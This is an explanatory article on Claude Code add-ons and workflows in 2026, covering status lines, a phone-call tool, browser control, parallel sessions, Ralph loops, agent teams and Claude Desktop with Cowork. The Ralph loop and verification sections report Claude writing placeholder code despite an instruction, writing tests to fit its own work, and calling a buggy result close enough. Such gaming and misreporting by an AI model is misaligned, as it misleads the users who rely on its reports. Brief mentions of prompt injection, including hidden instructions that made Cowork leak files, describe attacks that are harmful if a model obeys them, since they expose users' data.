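◐ Edit: cart.js | ✓ Read ×3
✓ Explore: Find the discount code (12s)
▸ Add tests for discounts (2/5)
```

The first line shows the model, the share of the context window in use, the project and the length of the session. The lines below it show the tools Claude is using, a subagent that has finished a search, and Claude's progress through its task list.

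HUD gets this information from two places. Claude Code runs the status line script and passes it data about the session, including the model and the number of tokens in the context window. Anthropic notes that the script runs on the user's computer and uses no tokens. The data also includes the location of the session's transcript, a file that records each step. HUD gets information about tools, subagents and tasks from the transcript.

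According to the project page, HUD updates about every 300 milliseconds, which is true only of a busy session. Claude Code runs the script after events such as a new message from Claude, and waits 300 milliseconds to group rapid changes. If the main session is idle while subagents work in the background, the display can go stale. Users of current versions can set a timer to refresh it.

A custom status line has a small drawback for beginners because Claude Code hides most of its keyboard hints when one is on, including the reminder that Escape interrupts Claude. Users who want only the context figure don't need HUD. They can type `/statusline` with a description such as "show context percentage", and Claude Code writes the script.

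In January, HUD could also show how much of a subscription's five-hour limit the user had used. For this it needed the credentials that Claude Code creates when the user logs in. Mintlify's documentation for HUD says HUD fetched the figure from Anthropic over the internet. Claude Code later began including usage limits in the status line data. The newer project page, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Claude hud* (2026), says HUD makes no network requests and doesn't collect credentials.

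By June, HUD had 25,520 stars, about 13 times as many as on 12 January. Watts was still developing it and had simplified the default display. It now has two lines, one for the project and one for context and usage, and users have to switch on the lines for tools, subagents and tasks. A new option counts how many times Claude Code has compacted the session. By default, the bar measures the full context window, so compaction can start before the bar reaches 100%.

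#### Claude Canvas

HUD only displays information, while Claude Canvas opens a panel beside the conversation where the user can answer by clicking. SkillsCat's *Canvas TUI Toolkit* reproduces the skill that tells Claude how to use Claude Canvas. The skill covers calendars, documents, and flights with seat maps.

If a user asks for a time when Alice and Bob are both free, Claude runs a command with their calendars as input. The command opens a tmux pane and draws the calendar there. When the user clicks on Thursday at two, the pane sends the choice back so Claude can continue with that exact time. When the pane shows a document, the user can select the passage that needs changing, which is easier than describing where it is.

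The panel shows only the data that Claude gives it. To offer real appointments or flights, Claude would need access to a calendar or a booking service. The user also needs a terminal that accepts mouse clicks.

Canvas was described on its project page as "a proof of concept" and unsupported. The last change recorded in January came on the 8th, little more than a day after the project began. By September it had 1,509 stars, only 175 more than in late January, and nobody had updated it for eight months. Canvas has at least one successor, tui-canvas, which Glama lists as originally based on Claude Canvas. tui-canvas has its own MCP server, so other agents can use the panels.

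#### CallMe

CallMe rings the user's phone when Claude has finished, is stuck or needs a decision. It is a local MCP server, so to the model a phone call is just another tool that returns text. A call works like this:

1. Claude calls a tool with a message, such as "The import works, but 40 customers have no email address. Should I skip them?"
2. The server has Telnyx or Twilio, companies that let programs make phone calls, ring the user.
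3. OpenAI's software turns the message into speech, and the user answers aloud.
4. The phone company sends the answer to the server. This requires ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private computer a public internet address.
5. OpenAI's speech recognition turns the answer into text, which the server returns to Claude as the result of the tool call.

Claude can then ask another question or hang up and go back to work. It can also tell the user to hold on while it searches for something.

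pkg.go.dev's *AgentCall* (2026), a version that another team wrote in the programming language Go and published on 19 January, credits CallMe with pioneering the idea. It estimates the running cost at about $0.05 a minute, plus $1.15 a month for a phone number. CallMe's costs will differ because it uses another company for speech, but either way the price is small compared with the trouble of setting up three accounts. The free version of ngrok also has limits that a user may run into.

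According to AgentCall's instructions, simple yes-or-no questions are better suited to text than to calls. For someone at their desk, a notification from the desktop app is even simpler. A call makes more sense when Claude has hit a problem that needs discussion and the user is out for a walk.

The phone tool places a call only when the model uses it, and the model isn't running while Claude Code waits for the user to approve a command. A user who leaves the desk with the default permissions may therefore come back to an unanswered prompt.

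Mowshowitz said the phone wasn't for him. CallMe was still updated occasionally in the spring, but its growth had slowed to 17 new stars in a month. Later plugins could do more, such as the one described in Patter's *Give Claude Code a phone number*, which accepts calls from the user and can also call other people, for instance to book a table.

#### Claude Code Docs

Claude Code Docs gives Claude the documentation for Claude Code, so that Claude can suggest improvements to the user's setup. A model's training data ends before the model is released, so Opus 4.5, for example, couldn't have learned about the changes in Claude Code 2.1.0 from training.

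Mowshowitz relayed a recommendation that the add-on was most useful for discovering new hooks. For example, if a user complains that Claude keeps forgetting to format its code, Claude might work from memory and add a line to CLAUDE.md. With the documentation, it can find the event that runs a command after each edit and copy the correct spelling of the settings.

The drawback is that documentation also takes up context, and the page on MCP alone runs to thousands of words. Anthropic's documentation pages now begin with a notice that points to an index of all the others. An agent can read the index and open only the page it needs, much as it does with tool search. If Claude can already fetch web pages, the index makes much of the add-on unnecessary.

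### Three ways to control a browser

Claude can read a documentation page by downloading it, but many websites require clicking, typing or logging in. Mowshowitz listed three ways of giving Claude a browser for this:

- **Anthropic's Chrome extension** works in the user's own Chrome browser, where the user may already be logged in to websites. Typing `claude --chrome` starts a session connected to it. Mowshowitz preferred this option.
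- **Chrome DevTools MCP**, from Google's Chrome team, gives Claude the inspection tools that web developers use. If a button does nothing, Claude can look for error messages and failed requests as well as clicking the button.
- **Playwright MCP**, from Microsoft, is based on a program for testing websites automatically. It suits repeated checks, such as filling in a form and confirming that the right page appears.

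All three rely on MCP. Claude Code treats the connection to Anthropic's extension as a built-in server, but users add the other two themselves, so in January the definitions of those two counted towards the space that tool search was meant to save. Willison preferred his agents to use Playwright's Python library directly. The agent writes a short script that opens the page and prints only the information it needs, so the rest of the page doesn't have to enter the context window.

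A successful prompt injection could do the most harm in the user's own browser, where Claude may have access to email or a bank account. Chrome DevTools MCP and Playwright MCP normally open a browser with a separate profile, which isn't logged in to anything until the user signs in. The separate profile is usually enough for testing a website under development. Ordering groceries or disputing a bill requires an account, so the user has to decide how closely to watch what Claude does with it.

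## Running several sessions at once and leaving them unattended

A large task can take Claude Code many minutes, and a user with only one session has to wait for it to finish. In January 2026, heavy users started other sessions in the meantime, and some left the agent working overnight. Parallel sessions must not interfere with each other, and an unattended session needs some check on its work other than the user's own review.

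### Cherny's ten to fifteen sessions

In his thread of 2 January, Boris Cherny said he ran five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten in the web version, where Claude works on Anthropic's computers. He also moved sessions between the two, typing `&` to send one from the terminal to the web and using the `--teleport` option to bring one back.

Several sessions in one folder can collide. Suppose one is adding discount codes to an online shop while another renames the function that calculates the total. The first runs the tests, which fail because the renaming is half finished, and Claude starts repairing a bug that doesn't exist. A Git worktree prevents this:

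```
git worktree add ../shop-discounts -b discounts
```

The command creates a second folder with its own copy of the project's files, on a new branch called `discounts`. The user starts one session in each folder, and edits in one don't appear in the other until someone merges the branches. If both sessions changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict instead of overwriting one change with the other. A separate checkout, which is a complete second download of the project, gives the same protection, but the user also has to keep its copy of the history up to date.

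Worktrees separate only the files, so two sessions that use the same test database can still corrupt each other's data. A new worktree also lacks anything Git doesn't track, which usually includes installed packages and the `.env` file that holds passwords.

Anthropic later built worktrees into Claude Code, so `claude --worktree` now creates the folder and starts the session. Anthropic's guide calls running three to five sessions this way the biggest productivity gain available. With a newer command, `/batch`, Claude asks the user questions about a large change and then splits the work among dozens or even hundreds of agents. Each agent works in its own worktree, tests its part and opens a pull request that someone still has to review.

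### Cantillon's eight folders

In an essay published in January, Molly Cantillon, who was building a product called NOX, described running eight sessions in parallel, each handling a different part of her life from its own folder: `nox`, `metrics`, `email`, `growth`, `trades`, `health`, `writing` and `personal`. The sessions exchanged information only through explicit handoffs. The `metrics` session might, for example, save a summary for the `growth` session to read. Where a service had no programming interface, Claude moved the mouse and typed. A Mac command, `caffeinate -i`, kept the computer awake while she slept or travelled. When a session finished, it texted her, and she replied to restart it.

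One of the jobs ran on a timer. It fetched usage figures for NOX, compared them with the code on GitHub and identified what needed building, according to passages in Marginal Revolution's *The Molly Cantillon manifesto, A Personal Panopticon* (2026). Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, described the essay as probably one of the most important of the year. Mowshowitz disagreed but recommended it to anyone who needed a push to see what the tool could do.

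Other readers doubted that she had written it. The pseudonymous AI commentator roon called it recognizable "claudeslop". Cantillon denied that Claude had written it, but Mowshowitz presumed that it had. The dispute has little bearing on whether the eight sessions existed. She described the mechanics but not how often the sessions made mistakes, which would matter most in the folder called `trades`.

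### The Ralph loop

Cantillon's sessions stopped when they finished a job and waited for her reply. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, had found a crude way to keep an agent going without one. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a cheerful and hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which he published in July 2025, the whole technique is one line:

```
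while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

This starts Claude Code with the instructions in `PROMPT.md` and restarts it with the same instructions each time it finishes, until somebody stops it. Each run begins with an empty context window, so anything the next run needs has to be in a file. Huntley's prompt tells Claude to read the specifications and a prioritized plan, choose the most important item, build it, run the tests, update the plan and save the changes in Git. On the next run, Claude reads the updated plan and chooses another item.

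Huntley insisted on one item per run because he found that results got worse as the context window filled. He used the method to build CURSED, a programming language whose keywords are Gen Z slang. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025, around the time an official plugin appeared. Cherny listed the plugin among his options for very long tasks.

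Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page gives the plugin's command, which a user might fill in like this:

```
/ralph-loop "Add discount codes. Print DONE when all tests pass." --max-iterations 10 --completion-promise "DONE"
```

1. Claude works on the request and ends its reply.
2. A hook that runs whenever Claude stops looks for the exact text "DONE".
3. If the text is missing, the hook blocks the stop and gives Claude the original prompt again.
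4. Claude continues from the files as it left them.
5. The loop ends when Claude prints "DONE" or after ten rounds.

Fans of the original one-line version disliked the plugin because it keeps everything in one session. Wojcik (2026) explains in *I mostly stopped using Ralph* that a wrong assumption from the second round is still in the context window in the seventh. In the one-line version, each run starts with only what is on disk, so the reason for a decision is lost unless Claude wrote it down. Dex also found that the plugin failed in cryptic ways unless he skipped permission prompts, and that deleting its state file at the wrong moment broke Claude Code in that folder.

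### Why a weak test defeats the loop

The plugin doesn't run any tests itself. It looks for a word, and Claude decides when to print it. A copy of the instructions, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, therefore tells users to rely on the limit on rounds as their main protection. Even if Claude reports honestly, the result is only as good as the tests in the prompt. Suppose the shop's only test of discount codes is this one:

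```
expect(total(100, "SAVE10")).toBe(90);
```

It checks that the code SAVE10 reduces a $100 order to $90. This function passes:

```
function total(price, code) {
  return code === "SAVE10" ? 90 : price;
}
```

It also charges $90 for a $20 order. Claude truthfully prints "DONE", and the loop ends. A higher limit on rounds wouldn't help, because Claude has no sign that work remains. A second test with a $20 order would expose the error.

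Huntley ran into a milder form of this. Claude tended to write placeholder code that compiled but did little, which he attributed to models having learned to aim for code that compiles. He added a line in capital letters forbidding it, but Claude sometimes ignored it, and he then ran further loops to find the placeholders and list them as work to do. A month into CURSED, he also noticed that his specifications defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, and that Claude had wasted a lot of time trying to satisfy both.

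Wojcik once started 50 rounds and went to bed. He didn't like the result in the morning, and he couldn't easily tell what to fix because small errors had built on one another. The tests had passed, but Claude had written them to match what it had built instead of what he needed. He also saw Claude use up round after round on a browser test it couldn't pass. It kept changing how the test located an element, based on a page structure it had imagined. Other runs froze on a permission request or when his credit ran out.

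The loop works better when its results are checked against something Claude doesn't control. In *Hello, this is Claude*, a programmer who writes as 0x4d44 describes using the plugin overnight to build software for internet phone calls, a job that once took large teams years. The program was tested against Asterisk, an established phone system. It worked well enough for Claude to call the programmer, though the programmer didn't know how it would handle heavy use.

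Mowshowitz quoted a shorter example from Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer. The automated tests on Hashimoto's project had started failing that morning, so he asked an agent to find the commit responsible with `git bisect` and fix it. `git bisect` repeatedly halves the range of possible commits, so searching 100 takes only about seven steps, each with a clear pass or fail. Hashimoto went to the bathroom and chatted in the hallway, and the repair was finished when he came back.

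Wojcik's other complaint was that planning, which he considered Claude Code's most valuable feature for hard work, requires a person to approve the plan. Another user, Danny Postma, had Claude interview him and then made a plan before starting a Ralph loop to carry it out. This settles only the questions Claude can foresee. For those that come up during an unattended run, Wojcik's script has Claude mark an ambiguous task "BLOCKED" and go on to the next.

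### Carson's two jobs a night

Ryan Carson, an entrepreneur, added a step in which the agent learned from the day's work. bra1ndump's *Code Factory + Ralph*, a set of notes on his method, dates his article to 28 January. His computer ran two jobs every night:

- At 10:30 pm, an agent went through the previous 24 hours of conversations, extracted lessons and added them to the project's AGENTS.md files.
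- At 11 pm, an agent downloaded the updated files, took the top priority from a set of reports, built it and opened a pull request.

The order matters because the second agent starts with the first one's lessons. If Claude learned in the afternoon that the shop's tests need a running database, the second agent would know this when it started work that night. It would also pick up any mistaken lesson, because nobody reads the file in the half hour between the jobs. A person can still reject the resulting pull request in the morning.

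Carson wrote the guide for Amp, a rival agent. A Claude Code user would substitute `claude -p`, which runs one prompt without a conversation, along with the flag that skips permission prompts. The configuration in bra1ndump's notes runs the project's tests and a type check, and stops after ten attempts. bra1ndump advises against using the method for exploratory work or security-sensitive code.

Dex settled on a similar routine through experience. He spent an hour, half of it with a colleague, preparing coding standards for a messy website, then let Ralph apply them for six hours. His team liked the result but never merged it, because the rest of the code had changed in the meantime. He switched to one small improvement a night, which was easier to review than 50 at once.

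### From Todos to Tasks

Huntley and Carson kept their plans in ordinary text files, partly because Claude Code's own to-do list disappeared with the session. In late January, Anthropic replaced these Todos with Tasks. Claude Code stores them on disk, in `~/.claude/tasks`, and one task can depend on another. Several sessions can share a list if the user starts each of them with the same name:

```
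CLAUDE_CODE_TASK_LIST_ID=discounts claude
```

Suppose the list contains three tasks: create a database table for discount codes, apply the codes at checkout, and write a help page. The checkout task depends on the table. One session can create the table while another writes the help page. When the first session marks its task complete, Claude Code broadcasts the change to the other session, and the checkout task becomes available. With a plain text file, each session would have to reread the file to detect the change, and two sessions might start the same task.

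Mowshowitz advised using Tasks for work in progress and keeping long-term plans elsewhere. The programmer Steve Yegge had released a similar tool, a to-do list for agents called Beads, in October 2025. In a later note on *Introducing Beads* (2025), Yegge says that Beads inspired Tasks and that Anthropic credited him in a blog post, then took the post down.

### Orchestrators and agent teams

A shared list doesn't assign tasks to particular agents, so some users built orchestrators, programs that start several agents, give them work and collect the results. The user elvis, who had made the image-generating skill, said orchestrators were great fun to build and could turn a computer into a "24-hour building machine".

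A guide by Rohit Ghumare, which Mowshowitz summarized, described three ways to coordinate agents. One supervisor can assign work to about three to eight agents. A larger group needs layers of supervisors, which add overhead. In a swarm, agents talk to each other directly, which is faster but messier. Mowshowitz preferred using one supervisor, then adding layers if necessary.

Janus preferred a system closer to a swarm, in which equal sessions message each other. If one session changed the format of an order number, it could send a message about the change to the session working on invoices without going through a supervisor. Janus wondered why Claude Code had nothing like it.

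Huntley thought all of this premature. In *everything is a ralph loop*, he repeated his argument that running several agents is like splitting a program into many small services, which is hard to manage even when the services behave predictably. He preferred one process doing one task at a time. Andrej Karpathy also found the talk of agent swarms "too much for right now".

On 5 February, Anthropic released agent teams as an experimental feature alongside Opus 4.6. Its *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a combination of the users' designs. One session, the lead, creates tasks and starts the other sessions, as a supervisor would. These teammates are full sessions that take tasks from a shared list, which tracks which tasks depend on others. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Each agent also has a mailbox, so any teammate can write to any other,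 as in janus's system.

Anthropic suggests using a team to investigate a bug with several possible causes. For a login failure, one teammate might check the database while another checks the browser code. If the first finds that the database never received the request, it can tell the second directly. A subagent would normally have to go through the main agent.

Teams cost more because every teammate is a separate Claude session with its own context window. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents for steps that must happen in order and for edits to the same file. Osmani writes in *Claude Code Swarms* that a request such as "Build me an app" wastes tokens while the agents struggle, whereas five clearly specified components give them work to divide. Teams also don't work with `claude -p`, so Carson's nightly job couldn't use one. Anthropic's documentation still described teams as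 experimental and off by default in October 2026.

### How much checking helps

Cherny considered verification the most important tip in his thread. He estimated that it would double or triple "quality" but didn't say what he meant by that. Anthropic's later guide also puts verification first but says only that it will "markedly improve" the result.

The reasoning behind the tip is sound, since an agent building a web page can't see that a button is off the edge of the screen unless it has a browser. With one, it can move the button and look again. The closest measurement, from Gloaguen and colleagues' study of instruction files, suggests that extra testing alone does little. Agents with instruction files tested more but succeeded about as often as agents without them. Both groups could run tests, however, so the study doesn't cover the comparison Cherny had in mind, between Claude with a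 way to check its work and Claude with none.

Claude also has to interpret the check correctly. Noam Brown, an AI researcher and poker expert, asked Claude Code to sanity-check a poker program it had written. A player with $100 in the pot who always folds should lose $100. The program gave a loss of $93, and Claude told him this was close enough, but the program had a bug in how it handled cards that other players couldn't hold. Brown caught it because he had spent years writing such programs.

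Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes this as a general bias in models toward answering yes when asked whether they have finished. For long tasks, Cherny either told Claude to have a background agent verify the work or used a hook that runs when Claude stops. The hook is more dependable but can apply only a test that somebody has written. Agent teams have a similar hook that can block a teammate from marking a task complete.

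Wojcik now uses two sessions in turn. The first runs the cheaper Sonnet model and builds a feature. The second runs Opus, starts with an empty context window, and reviews and fixes the feature. He found that the second session caught things the first had missed, though he didn't count them.

### Money, attention and code nobody reads

The cost of a Ralph loop depends on the job. Workroom Productions used one to add daylight saving time to a small program. Each round took five to ten minutes and cost $1–2, and the whole change took most of an hour and cost about $10. Running the loop for eight hours overnight at that rate would cost around $100. Piper Street Software's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop Isn’t a Strategy* repeats an online discussion's figure of about $14,000 for the months of work on CURSED.

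In reply to the general complaint, Mowshowitz said that tokens usually matter less than human time or the quality of the result, so some waste is acceptable. That holds when the result is usable, but after a night like Wojcik's, the user pays for the tokens and then spends the morning finding out what went wrong.

The user's limited attention is a harder problem. Theo Browne, a developer who makes videos about programming, complained in January that existing tools made it hard to supervise several agents on several projects. Mowshowitz thought much of this was a lack of skill but agreed that switching between tasks takes considerable effort. Any of Cherny's 10 to 15 sessions could need an answer at any moment. *Hello, this is Claude*, written by someone who had spent 15 years on call for live computer systems, describes the calls as useful but irritating and includes a joke about being "on-call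 for Claude". Anthropic has since added a single screen for starting and monitoring background sessions. It shows which session needs the user's input, but the user still has to remember what that session was doing.

The third objection is that people stop understanding their own software. Huntley asked who needs to maintain the code, and argued that if agents do, more loops can fix whatever goes wrong. Roon predicted that many companies would soon give up on understanding the code they commit. He expected this to eventually cause an unusually hard bug, which somebody would fix anyway. Karpathy was more cautious. He found that the agents' mistakes had changed from typing errors to subtle misconceptions, and he advised watching them "like a hawk" on any code that mattered.

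Five months later, the programmer Armin Ronacher reported in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that he had tried the approach with newer models and had little success on code he cared about. He found that models respond to each failure by adding a local defence. If some of a shop's orders lack a customer number, an agent may make every function cope with the missing number, when the better fix is to stop the shop from saving such orders. One unnecessary defence is easy to remove, but a loop adds more with every round, so the program looks more robust while getting harder to understand. He thought hands-off work was producing worse code than he got the previous autumn, when people stepped in more often.

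He reported good results where the code already existed in another form or didn't have to last. He had used a loop to translate one of his own projects into another programming language, and found loops excellent for speed experiments and security scans. From the start, Huntley had recommended Ralph only for new projects. He expected it to get them about 90% finished with an experienced engineer guiding it, and said he would never use it on an existing codebase.

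## Using Claude Code on one's own machine through Claude Desktop

Most people who published setups in January 2026 worked in a terminal. Those who preferred a graphical interface could run the same agent in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Mac and Windows. Mowshowitz described this as using "local Claude Code", because the agent runs on the user's machine, though the model runs remotely.

### What "local" means

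In a local session, Claude Code reads files and runs commands on the user's computer, while the model runs on remote servers. If a user asks why an online shop's total is wrong, Claude Code opens `cart.js` and sends its contents to the model along with the question. The user therefore needs an internet connection, and code leaves the computer even in a local session. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, local sessions send conversations and code to Anthropic unless the user's organization has chosen another provider.

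In a cloud session, the agent also runs on Anthropic's computers and works on a copy of the project from GitHub. It keeps running after the user closes the app or shuts down the laptop, and the subscription covers the computing time. But it can't access anything that exists only on the laptop, such as edits the user hasn't uploaded or a test database running there.

In January, users also gained a way to run the model itself at home. Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs open models, which anyone may use on their own hardware. Its version 0.14 began to accept requests in the format that Anthropic's servers use, so Claude Code could send its requests there:

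```
export ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://localhost:11434
export ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN=ollama
claude --model qwen3-coder
```

The first line gives Claude Code the address of Ollama on the same computer. The second supplies a login token, which Claude Code needs but Ollama ignores. The third starts a session with an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Local session | Cloud session | Claude Code with Ollama |
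| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files and commands | User's computer | Anthropic's computers | User's computer |
| Model | Remote servers | Remote servers | User's computer |
| If the laptop is switched off | Work stops | Work continues | Work stops |

Ollama can run a model on the user's own machine, which keeps the code there and avoids usage limits. However, the model isn't Claude, and models small enough for a laptop were much weaker than Opus 4.5. Claude Code's long prompts also take up a lot of memory. Ollama offers larger models on its own servers, but using them sends the code off the machine.

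The Ollama commands are for the terminal. According to Anthropic, the desktop app now sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` itself and ignores the user's value in local sessions. To use other models in the app, a user has to connect it to a gateway, a program that passes requests on to those models.

### A desktop session in January

Anthropic added Claude Code to the Claude Desktop app on 24 November 2025, the day it released Opus 4.5, according to an announcement reproduced by TestingCatalog. BGR's *Claude Opus 4.5 Is Official* described the desktop version as a research preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented it mainly as a way to run several sessions at once, with one agent fixing bugs, another researching on GitHub and a third updating documentation. According to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, the app included its own copy of Claude Code and kept it up to date.

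A user who wanted to add discount codes to the shop would have gone through these steps:

1. Choose the shop's folder.
2. Choose whether to run the session locally or in the cloud.
3. Choose a permission mode.
4. Type the request. The user can start a second session for the help page while the first one works.
5. Look through the changed lines, ask for corrections, and have Claude save the result in Git and open a pull request.

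The app gave each session its own Git worktree, as Bind, another AI vendor, explained in its guide to the preview. This was convenient for anyone running sessions in parallel, because terminal users had to set up worktrees themselves. It could also confuse beginners. Claude might report that it had changed `cart.js`, but the user would still find the old version in the project's original folder, because the new one was in the worktree. The user had to merge the worktree's branch to get the change into the original folder.

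In other ways, the January version was basic. It had no plan mode, so a user who wanted to see a plan first had to ask for one and either trust Claude to wait or refuse any edits it proposed too early. It also had no built-in terminal and couldn't show the user's website running beside the conversation.

### What experienced users missed

Mowshowitz found the app a bit friendlier than the terminal and noted that some people liked it a lot more. He stayed with the terminal because he thought he should get good at it before rejecting it, although he found editing his prompts there annoying.

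Mowshowitz objected that the app lacked some functions for experienced users. He cited Daniel San, who even after some configuration work still missed branch management, a command for creating a new repository folder, and plugin imports from marketplaces (catalogues of plugins). Mowshowitz attributed these gaps to "the web interface", though he was discussing the desktop app, so some of San's complaints may have been about Claude Code in the browser.

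Anthropic filled in many of the missing features over the next six months:

| Date in 2026 | New in the desktop app |
| --- | --- |
| Late January or early February | Plan mode, and a notification when Claude needs approval |
| 10 February | An option to skip all permission prompts |
| 20 February | Previews of the user's running app, code review, and monitoring of pull requests |
| Mid-April | A terminal, a file editor, movable panes, and the same plugins as in the terminal version |
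| 8 May | A notification when a session finishes |
| Week of 29 June | A Linux version, in beta |

Cherny announced plan mode and the first notifications together. Mowshowitz said the notifications might get him to leave the terminal. A user with five sessions could easily overlook one that was waiting for approval. Until May, however, the app didn't notify users when a session had finished, according to Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026).

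An Anthropic employee announced the option to skip prompts, and recommended it for trusted environments, in a post reproduced by Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers. Blockchain.News' *Claude Code Desktop Update* (2026) gives a date for the preview and review features. According to Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, the same release let terminal users type `/desktop` to move a session into the app with its full context, so they no longer had to choose between the terminal and the app at the start of a task.

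Of San's three gaps, the one in plugins closed first. By early spring, the app had a plugin browser with access to marketplaces. In April, Anthropic redesigned the app around parallel sessions (MacRumors, *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions*, 2026). Anthropic's page on the redesign, *Riprogettare Claude Code su desktop per gli agenti paralleli*, says that the app "now has parity with CLI plugins" (CLI, or command-line interface, means the terminal version). A plugin that a user had installed for the terminal would therefore work in the app too.

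It is harder to tell when the app gained branch management. It had a menu for choosing the starting branch by 9 June, when Anthropic fixed a bug that left the menu empty in some remote sessions (Anthropic, 2026). The lack of branch controls mattered less after April, when the app gained a terminal where users could run any Git command.

In the terminal, `git init shop` also creates a repository folder in one line. In January, the simplest option for Claude Desktop users was to create the folder in Finder on a Mac or File Explorer on Windows and then select it in the app. From 5 May, a session with no chosen folder started in the user's home folder, where Claude could create a new folder on request.

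### What carries over from the terminal

A user who switches to the app keeps most of their setup, because local sessions read the same files as the terminal version. Anthropic lists what the two share:

| Part of the setup | In a local desktop session |
| --- | --- |
| CLAUDE.md files | The same files apply |
| Permission rules and hooks | The same files apply, but there is no `/permissions` menu |
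| Skills in `~/.claude/skills` | Claude Code loads them |
| MCP servers added in the terminal version | Claude Code loads them, along with any from the app's chat |
| Conversations | Each version keeps its own, and `/desktop` moves one across |

Cherny's list of approved commands would therefore work in the app. To change it, he would have to edit the settings file or go back to the terminal, because typing `/permissions` in the app only brings up a message that the command isn't available.

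MCP servers are the most confusing part. Claude Desktop keeps a list of servers for ordinary chats in `claude_desktop_config.json`. Claude Code sessions in the app also use that list, but the terminal version doesn't read it. If a user connects a database while chatting in the app, Claude Code can reach it in the app but not in the terminal. On a Mac or in Windows Subsystem for Linux, the command `claude mcp add-from-claude-desktop` copies the servers to the terminal version. If the terminal version's list also contains a server named `database`, the app uses the definition from its own file, so the same request could reach the test database in one version and the live one in the other.

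Shell variables, which programmers often use to store keys and settings, also caused trouble. Suppose the shop's tests need a key that the user has set in `~/.zshrc`, a file that a Mac's terminal reads when it opens. The tests pass when Claude runs them in the terminal version. As late as September 2026, they could fail in the app, because an app opened from the Dock took only the list of program locations and some of Claude Code's own variables from that file. The user had to enter the key again in the app's settings. Claude Code has passed on variables like this key since version 2.1.304.

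Cloud sessions need more preparation because they load only the skills in the project or the user's Claude account, not those in the user's home folder. The app can also run sessions on another computer through SSH (a standard way to log in to a remote machine), and these use the skills and settings stored on that computer. A user who moves a task off the laptop may therefore find a familiar command missing, even though the app looks the same.

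### Cowork

On 12 January, Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for general office work, in Claude Desktop. At first, only Mac users with the expensive Max subscription could use it. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* says Cowork and Claude Code "run on the same engine". Anthropic had built Cowork in a week and a half, using Claude Code.

Cowork runs inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, according to the guide *Claude Desktop App*. In a local Claude Code session, commands run directly on the user's computer unless the user sets up a sandbox. Cowork's virtual machine limits the damage from a bad command, and the user doesn't have to configure it.

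It can't protect the folder the user has shared with Cowork, because the agent has to change files there to do its job. Later in January, as Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic made Cowork ask for permission before every deletion. Within days of the launch, security researchers had also shown that hidden instructions could make Cowork leak a user's files.

Dean Ball, who had given Claude Code its own virtual machine, thought Cowork was probably better for many users simply because of its interface. He particularly liked being able to comment on an item in Claude's to-do list without interrupting its work. For example, if the list for a sales report included "Compare with last year", the user could add the comment "Leave out December".

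Ball still preferred Claude Code to Cowork for his own work because Opus seemed more capable there. He didn't know whether the harness was better, the restrictions were looser, or both. He based this on impression rather than a test. Since the two products share an engine, any real difference probably came from their instructions, tools or permissions. Ball expected the graphical version to win eventually because its designers have more room to experiment, for example with ways to supervise several agents. He bet that Cowork or something like it would become his default within 6–12 months.

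Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, tested how easily a Claude Code user could switch to Cowork. Over the previous year, he had used Claude Code to build dozens of small scripts that sent email, drafted replies, researched startups and updated his firm's contact records. He kept them all in one folder and had to use them through the terminal. He asked Cowork to read the folder, and in eleven steps it went through the scripts and added them to its memory. Tunguz said he could then use a different interface to do everything he had done the day before.

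This worked because the scripts were ordinary programs that any agent could read and run. Skills and plugins are less portable because Cowork takes them from the user's Claude account, not the `~/.claude` folder, so users would have to add their terminal skills to the account. When Tunguz switched to Cowork, it was slow, crashed twice on startup, and changed the authorization settings of his Claude Code installation. He still thought its promise was worth the trouble, and imagined companies giving new employees a laptop with Cowork and a folder of tools for their job.

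### The app in late 2026

Claude Desktop now combines chat, Cowork and Claude Code. It runs on Mac, Windows and, since the summer, two versions of Linux. Claude Code needs a paid subscription but no separate installation. Anthropic suggests that new users start with a small project they know well.

The January steps are still recognizable, but one important default has changed. As late as September, Anthropic's documentation said the app gave each session in a Git project its own worktree. In the November version, worktrees are off by default and Claude edits the project folder itself. A beginner will now find the new `cart.js` where they expect it, but anyone who runs many sessions at once, as Cherny does, has to turn worktrees on before starting each session or make them the default in a saved environment.

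Users can also lose work in a worktree. When a user archives a session to clear it from the list, the app may delete changes not yet committed to Git. Anthropic added a warning in May, but the app can still delete new files without asking after a pull request merges. It is safest to commit anything worth keeping first.

Several of the add-ons and workarounds from January now have built-in equivalents. A card beside the conversation shows how full the context window is, as Claude HUD did in the terminal. The user can follow a local session from a phone, or use the phone to send a task to Dispatch, a part of Cowork that can start a Claude Code session on the computer. The phone gets a notification when that session finishes or needs approval. This replaces much of what CallMe did, and the user doesn't need accounts at three other companies.

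Sessions can also exchange messages, as janus had wanted. A user can type, "Tell the payments session the order format changed," and Claude passes it on. The receiving session reads the message when it finishes what it is doing, and its own permission settings still apply. This tool reaches only sessions that the app runs on the user's computer or over SSH. With nine sessions open in the terminal and two in the app, Claude in one app session would list only the other app session. A separate messaging feature, however, can reach the terminal sessions.

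The app also does some of the checking that Cherny recommended. By default, after every edit to a website, Claude starts the site in a browser pane, takes a screenshot, clicks buttons and fills in forms. A user can turn this check off for a project by adding `"autoVerify": false` to `.claude/launch.json`.

Reviewing the code is easier too. The user can click on changed lines, write comments such as "This should apply before tax", and send them all together. Once Claude has opened a pull request, the app monitors the project's automated tests. The user can turn on one setting that has Claude try to fix any failing tests and another that merges the pull request when everything passes. With both on, the tests may be the only check on Claude's work before it enters the shared copy of the project.

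The browser pane uses its own profile, which doesn't include the user's saved logins. Claude can open outside websites there, but it asks before acting on each new one. The classifier behind auto mode reviews Claude's clicks and typing on those sites even when the user has turned off permission prompts.

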